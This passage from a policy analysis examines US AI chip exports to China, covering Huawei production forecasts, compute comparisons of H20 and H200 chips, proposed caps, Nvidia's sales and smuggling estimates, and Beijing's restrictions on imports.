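The three forecasts agree fairly well, but all of them rely on Huawei's product plans and on SemiAnalysis's research into Chinese factories, so an error in either would affect all three.

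### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Most published forecasts of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output now look much too low. In June 2025, the Commerce Department predicted no more than 200,000 chips. People familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The Council on Foreign Relations called its own figure of 800,000 "very aggressive", but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced that many.

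Foreign parts account for much of the difference. Huawei evaded the controls to obtain nearly 3 million Ascend processor dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted its sale. Each Ascend 910C chip needs two dies and eight stacks, so the stockpile held enough memory for more than a million chips.

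The Commerce Department may have been less wrong than it seems. In a letter of August 25, 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar described the 200,000 figure as the number of chips Huawei could make "indigenously". But a forecast of what Chinese factories could make unaided is a poor guide to export policy, because a chip with a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory runs AI models just as well as one made entirely in China.

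The forecasters underestimated the number of Huawei chips by a factor of four, but they were still right that Huawei was far behind Nvidia. If 800,000 chips came to 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025, then 200,000 would have come to a little over 1%. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips that year, and most were Blackwells several times as powerful as Huawei's 910C.

Huawei's output in 2026 still relies on the same parts. Measured by rated speed, chips with foreign memory provide roughly two fifths of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, after which Huawei will depend on CXMT, smugglers and designs without HBM. The shortage, which is why imports add to China's total computing power, is therefore likely to last through at least 2027.

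### What a million H20s amount to

All the estimates above measure processing power. For the H20, which has little processing power and fast memory, the choice of measure changes the answer eightfold:

| One million chips | H100-equivalents by processing power | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 150,000 | 1,190,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,000,000 | 1,430,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 760,000 | 960,000 |
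| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 510,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (with HBM) | 510,000 | 1,190,000 |

The H20 has 296 TFLOP/s of 8-bit processing power, about 15% of the H100's 1,979, and 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 1.2 times the H100's 3.35. Processing power matters more for training, while bandwidth matters more for decode, the stage when a model generates its output.

Applying the table to Huawei's expected 2026 production gives about 1.15 million H100-equivalents by bandwidth. A million H20s would thus equal about a sixth of Huawei's output in processing power and slightly more than all of it in bandwidth. Sales on that scale would add relatively little to China's capacity to train models but a great deal to the number of users or AI agents it can serve.

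Estimates of the computing power of the H20s that China already owns also depend on the measure used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s before sales halted in April 2025, and counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, they equal 1.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk acknowledges that its unit understates the H20's value for inference.

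### Moolenaar's cap

Moolenaar's August letter proposed two limits. The first, a "rolling technical threshold", expanded on his July request for a limit just above China's own capability. The Commerce Department would set it from yearly intelligence assessments, using processing power, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. The second would cap China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips combined, at 10% of America's.

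On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, with Nvidia's output standing in for America's compute and Huawei's for China's production, the cap works out as follows:

- 10% of 23 million is 2.3 million H100-equivalents.
- Subtracting Huawei's 0.88 million leaves about 1.4 million for imports.

That would allow 1.4 million H200s, if the threshold permitted a chip with a third more processing power than the 910C. This is fewer than the 2 million that Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January rule could permit.

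This calculation leaves out a lot. Many of Nvidia's chips go to buyers outside the United States, which would lower the cap, while Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, which would raise it. Huawei's Chinese rivals, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would all use up some of the allowance. The cap's effect also depends on the unit used. A cap measured in processing power would leave room for 9.5 million H20s, which together have the memory bandwidth of about 11 million H100s.

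The largest omission is the chips each country already has. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country and that Chinese companies rent another 1 million elsewhere, out of some 20 million worldwide. Even if the United States owned every chip outside China, a tenth of its stock would be only 1.8 million, about what China already has. A cap on yearly additions would allow more than a million H200s, while a cap on the total stock would allow almost none. In his letter, Moolenaar refers to "aggregate" compute, which suggests the stock, but he describes it as the sum of Chinese production and imports, which could mean either the stock or yearly additions.

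Phillips-Robins and Tan like the idea of a ratio but would set it slightly looser, at about 8 or 9 to 1. They estimate the current ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1, a range too wide to tell whether China is already over Moolenaar's limit. They also doubt that intelligence agencies are suited to counting chips, and point out that one bad yearly estimate could wrongly allow or block a whole year of orders. A government that adopted a cap would have to decide in advance whether it would rather risk allowing too many sales or blocking too many.

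### The sales so far

Actual sales have been far smaller than the forecasters' scenarios. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

No public price for these H200s has turned up, but Epoch AI, in its list of smuggling cases, values about 5,600 H100s at $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because the H200 is better than the H100 and the $2.4 billion may include servers and other equipment. The estimate is consistent with an AsiaOne report that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten buyers got that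 many, the total would be 100,000.

A sale of 96,000 H200s adds computing power equal to about 11% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. AsiaOne also reports that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. They would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so the quarter's revenue can't include most of them. Letting them in would add computing power equal to two thirds of Huawei's yearly production.

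### Smuggled and rented chips

Licensed chips can also replace American chips that China would have obtained another way. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's compute.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One estimate started from indictments and news reports of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then allowed for undetected cases by assuming that about a quarter are detected. The other multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by the amount each one handles. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to give some confidence in the result, although some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

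The documented cases are also few. Two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China. Trade records offer some separate support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

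Phillips-Robins argued in December 2025 that if the United States sold only a few hundred thousand H200s, many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise smuggle or rent. Epoch AI provides a little evidence for this, noting that gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the H20 ban. Legal sales to these buyers would add less compute than the simple test suggests, and the United States would at least know where the chips went. But sales in the millions would far exceed what smugglers supply, and most of those chips would add new compute.

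### What the models can't measure

None of these estimates can show whether sales make China dependent, because they assume that sales have little or no effect on Chinese chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations added its 3 million H200s to an unchanged forecast of Chinese production, and the Institute for Progress expected exports to do little to slow Chinese chipmaking. That may well be right while Huawei sells everything it can make. But according to the dependence argument, losing sales to American chips would reduce Huawei's output several years later.

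Chip counts also don't measure how people use the chips. A company with 10,000 H200s would add the same amount to China's computing power whether it wrote all its code for CUDA or trained a model on them and then adapted it to run on Ascend. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of which chips Chinese developers supported and what Huawei and its investors did when American chips were available and when they were not.

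## What Beijing, Chinese buyers and Chinese AI developers did

Since July 2025, Washington has offered China the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Many Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but Beijing blocked most of the sales. These events test several of each side's predictions, but only roughly, because both governments kept changing their rules at the same time.

### Beijing turns against the H20

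On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington said H20 sales could resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden functions that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. The agency cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's study of the Chinese debate for Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory. Nvidia denied the allegation. Members of the U.S. Congress were already proposing to require location tracking in exported chips, which gave the worry some basis.

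In August, Beijing shifted its pressure to the buyers. It told three regulators to find ways of steering companies away from the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, which retells a Financial Times report. Some senior leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting". In China, talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, when Britain forced the country to accept the opium trade. Companies held back orders, although Nvidia had expected strong demand and ordered more H20s from its manufacturer. The government also told data centers to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers.

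In September, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law by violating the terms on which China approved its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card made for China. The official reasons for China's steps against Nvidia ranged from concerns about backdoors to the Mellanox purchase, but every step made Nvidia's chips harder to buy.

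### Rationing the H200

Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 but never banned the chip outright. Wang and Delach report that by early 2026 it had authorized Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to buy about 400,000 of them, but on terms so strict that the companies had not yet placed orders. Officials were also considering a rule that would tie each H200 order to a quota of Chinese chips.

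By July the plan had narrowed, and officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favor Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The Information first reported this, according to a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

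The split between training and inference weakens the argument that chip sales keep China dependent. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Beijing was admitting American chips where it had no good substitute and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. H200s bought on those terms take few customers from Huawei. They also go to training, the use that worries American critics most, though so far in small numbers.

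### The Chinese debate

Wang and Delach describe two camps in Chinese state media and policy commentary. The camp in favor of buying starts from the shortage of compute. China has the engineers and the applications, on this view, but without enough top-end chips its companies train models more slowly and can't offer them as widely. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview in July 2025 acknowledging that the Nvidia chip then on offer could not meet the training needs of models with a trillion weights. (The study calls this chip the H200, but it must have been the H20.)

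The self-reliance camp has four objections:

- Washington can cut off the supply again. It stopped H20 exports without warning in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. Economic Daily, another state newspaper, argued that December that a temporary loosening could not repair the lost trust.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies need large orders and feedback from users.
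- Foreign chips might contain means of surveillance or remote shutdown.
- Code written for CUDA would make it more expensive to move to Huawei's software later. The People's Daily interview accused Nvidia of using CUDA to lock in its customers.

The objections about lost customers and CUDA rest on the same claims as the dependence argument. Chinese commentators agree with Huang that developers who build on CUDA find it hard to leave, and that Nvidia's presence holds back Chinese rivals. Their agreement is decent evidence for both claims, since they have no reason to flatter Nvidia. But it also counts against the policy, because the more Beijing believes the chips create dependence, the more reason it has to keep them out. Lutnick and Sacks gave it more reason to do so by describing the strategy on television.

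State media are an imperfect guide to what officials think. If Beijing is holding out for a better chip, for example, party-controlled newspapers are unlikely to report it.

### What Nvidia sold

| Period | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, before the April halt |
| May–July 2025 | no H20s |
| August–October 2025 | about $50 million of H20s |
| January to mid-July 2026 | "very few" H200s |
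| August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products |

The dollar figures come from Nvidia's quarterly reports, whose quarters end a few days before the calendar months do. At about $11,500 per chip, $50 million in sales is about 4,300 H20s, compared with about 400,000 in the quarter before the halt. Washington was partly responsible for the low sales at first, because in late August 2025 it still had not put its 15% revenue share into a regulation. By November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, was blaming geopolitics and Chinese competition for the lack of large orders.

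H200 shipments also started slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told a House committee on July 14, 2026, that shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The State Department had delayed licenses early in the year, according to Wang and Delach, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. By mid-July, Washington had approved about ten buyers, and the main obstacle was in Beijing.

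Even in the best quarter, these sales made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, which is weak support for the claim that China pays for Nvidia's research.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is harder to measure. The best-known figure comes from Huang, who said in October 2025, while arguing for looser controls, that it had fallen from 95% to zero. Zero roughly matched H20 sales that autumn but was no longer accurate a year later. If Chinese buyers spend $50 billion a year on AI chips, as Huang had estimated, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales was about a fifth of one quarter's spending. Both figures cover only new, legal sales, so they leave out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought earlier and still use.

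### Why shipments stopped in November

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, over his personal conduct, including an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the center of a smuggling investigation. Five days later Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

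The halt in sales has at least three plausible causes. First, Beijing was still refusing large imports, and with the stockpile in Hong Kong still waiting to enter the mainland, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Second, the early permissions may have run out, since the quarter's revenue roughly matches sales of 10,000 chips to each of the ten approved buyers. Third, Nvidia may have become more cautious. On the day Kress spoke, it announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

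The BIS rule issued the day before Kress spoke is a weaker explanation, because it didn't change the requirements for direct H200 sales. Beijing's refusals probably mattered most, but they don't fully explain a complete stop, since Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of chips while the refusals were in force.

Chips "sold to China" can include chips in Hong Kong, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Kessler also counted the two together. Chips that, according to James, must stay outside the mainland could therefore be kept in Hong Kong under the same licenses, which is probably how the stockpile arose. Nearly all of the stockpile must have arrived after Kessler spoke in July, but the quarter's revenue is too small to include most of it. The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two anonymous people and may be too high.

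Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that his absence had already led some customers in China to cancel or delay orders. On the day he returned, the United States put Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on its trade blacklist. Alibaba called the allegation that the subsidiary had diverted chips "erroneous". Huang did not mention the H200 in his written statement to the Senate on December 3, and no report of renewed shipments had appeared by December 5.

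### What Chinese developers used

DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip ban was the company's main constraint. After its R1 model became famous in January 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the attempt had failed, even with Huawei engineers on site, and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend for inference. This is one report about one company, but it supports both Huang's claim that switching is hard and the critics' claim that Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia.

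Inference has moved to Chinese chips more easily than training. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp ran on Huawei's Ascend chips the day it was released in September 2025. DeepSeek published some of the model's key routines in both CUDA and TileLang, a programming language that can be used to program chips from several makers. That fits Dwarkesh Patel's point that the largest AI developers depend less on CUDA.

In January 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend hardware. Zhipu had been on an American trade blacklist for a year, so it had more reason than most to accept the difficulty of training on Ascend, and an image generator of that size is much easier to train than a leading language model. In July 2026 Beijing still included DeepSeek among the companies it offered H200s for training. Officials pushing self-reliance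 would have had little reason to make that exception if Ascend had become good enough for the work.

Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than it had planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Alibaba said the same month that it couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with orders. American cloud companies were making similar complaints, so these statements don't prove that export controls caused the shortage. Earlier in 2025, Tencent had said its chip stockpile would last for several more generations of model training.

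AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The figure comes from a single source, but if it is roughly right, mainland buyers became much more desperate for Nvidia chips in the same year that Washington was willing to sell them.

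Chinese companies also kept ordering from Nvidia where they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price was above $35 billion, almost 15 times the licensed Hopper revenue of Nvidia's best quarter. Supporters of sales can fairly cite the orders as evidence that these companies still want Nvidia's platform, even in a weak form, but the companies may equally be taking any chip they can get. The orders may never be delivered, since Beijing stopped a similar card in 2025.

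Chinese buyers were also building their own alternatives. While Nvidia waited for H200 licenses in early 2026, Alibaba went ahead with the Zhenwu 810E, a high-end chip for both training and inference. This mildly supports Allen's view that selling chips to Chinese companies would not make them loyal customers. The evidence would be stronger if Alibaba had been able to buy all the H200s it wanted.

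### Why Beijing refused

Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance explains more of its actions than any other motive. It accounts for the rule that data centers buy half their chips from domestic makers, the possible quota attached to each H200, and the decision to allow the chip for training but discourage its use for inference. Beijing has also subsidized domestic chipmaking, by as much as $70 billion according to Wang and Delach.

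Lutnick's remark may explain the timing of the August 2025 guidance, but it can't explain much of what came later. The summons over backdoors was about a different complaint, and officials were still holding back H200s more than a year after the interview.

It is harder to rule out that Beijing is bargaining. Horowitz had warned that China might refuse the H200 in the hope of getting Blackwell, and the antitrust finding came out while Chinese and American negotiators were meeting in Madrid. A government holding out for better chips would behave much as Beijing has, taking a few chips for urgent needs and showing that it could do without the rest. Washington has not offered Blackwell chips, and only such an offer would distinguish between the two explanations.

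Beijing could refuse the chips more easily because Chinese companies had other ways to get access to them. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports in December 2026 that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix. Small numbers of H200s also reached the mainland through intermediaries. But the price of an H200 server tripled, which suggests that smuggling and renting did not meet most of the demand. These routes seem to have let Beijing tolerate a shortage, but they don't seem to be why it created one.

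The grace period for the November rule on remote access ends in February 2027, and Beijing's response may help show why it has refused to release the chips in Hong Kong. If it releases them once renting becomes harder, access to foreign data centers was probably an important reason for its refusal. If it still refuses, self-reliance is more likely to be its main motive.

### What steady sales since 2022 might have done

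Huang argues more broadly that the United States should never have given up the Chinese market. Events since July 2025 are weak evidence for or against that claim, because Chinese companies had by then faced almost three years of controls and had just lost access to the H20 overnight. The controls caused some of their distrust. A company that had been free to buy H100s every year since 2022 might have seen no reason to try Ascend. It would also have had far more compute, and Beijing might have imposed its quotas anyway.

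The sales that took place were too few to show whether American competition shrinks Huawei. Memory supply limited Huawei's production throughout, so a few thousand H20s, or even 100,000 H200s, could hardly have left it with unsold chips.

The Chinese market was closest to open before October 2022. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, yet Nvidia kept nearly the whole market. That favors the argument that sales keep China dependent. But Huawei had few chips to sell for much of that time, because it was cut off from its Taiwanese suppliers in 2020.
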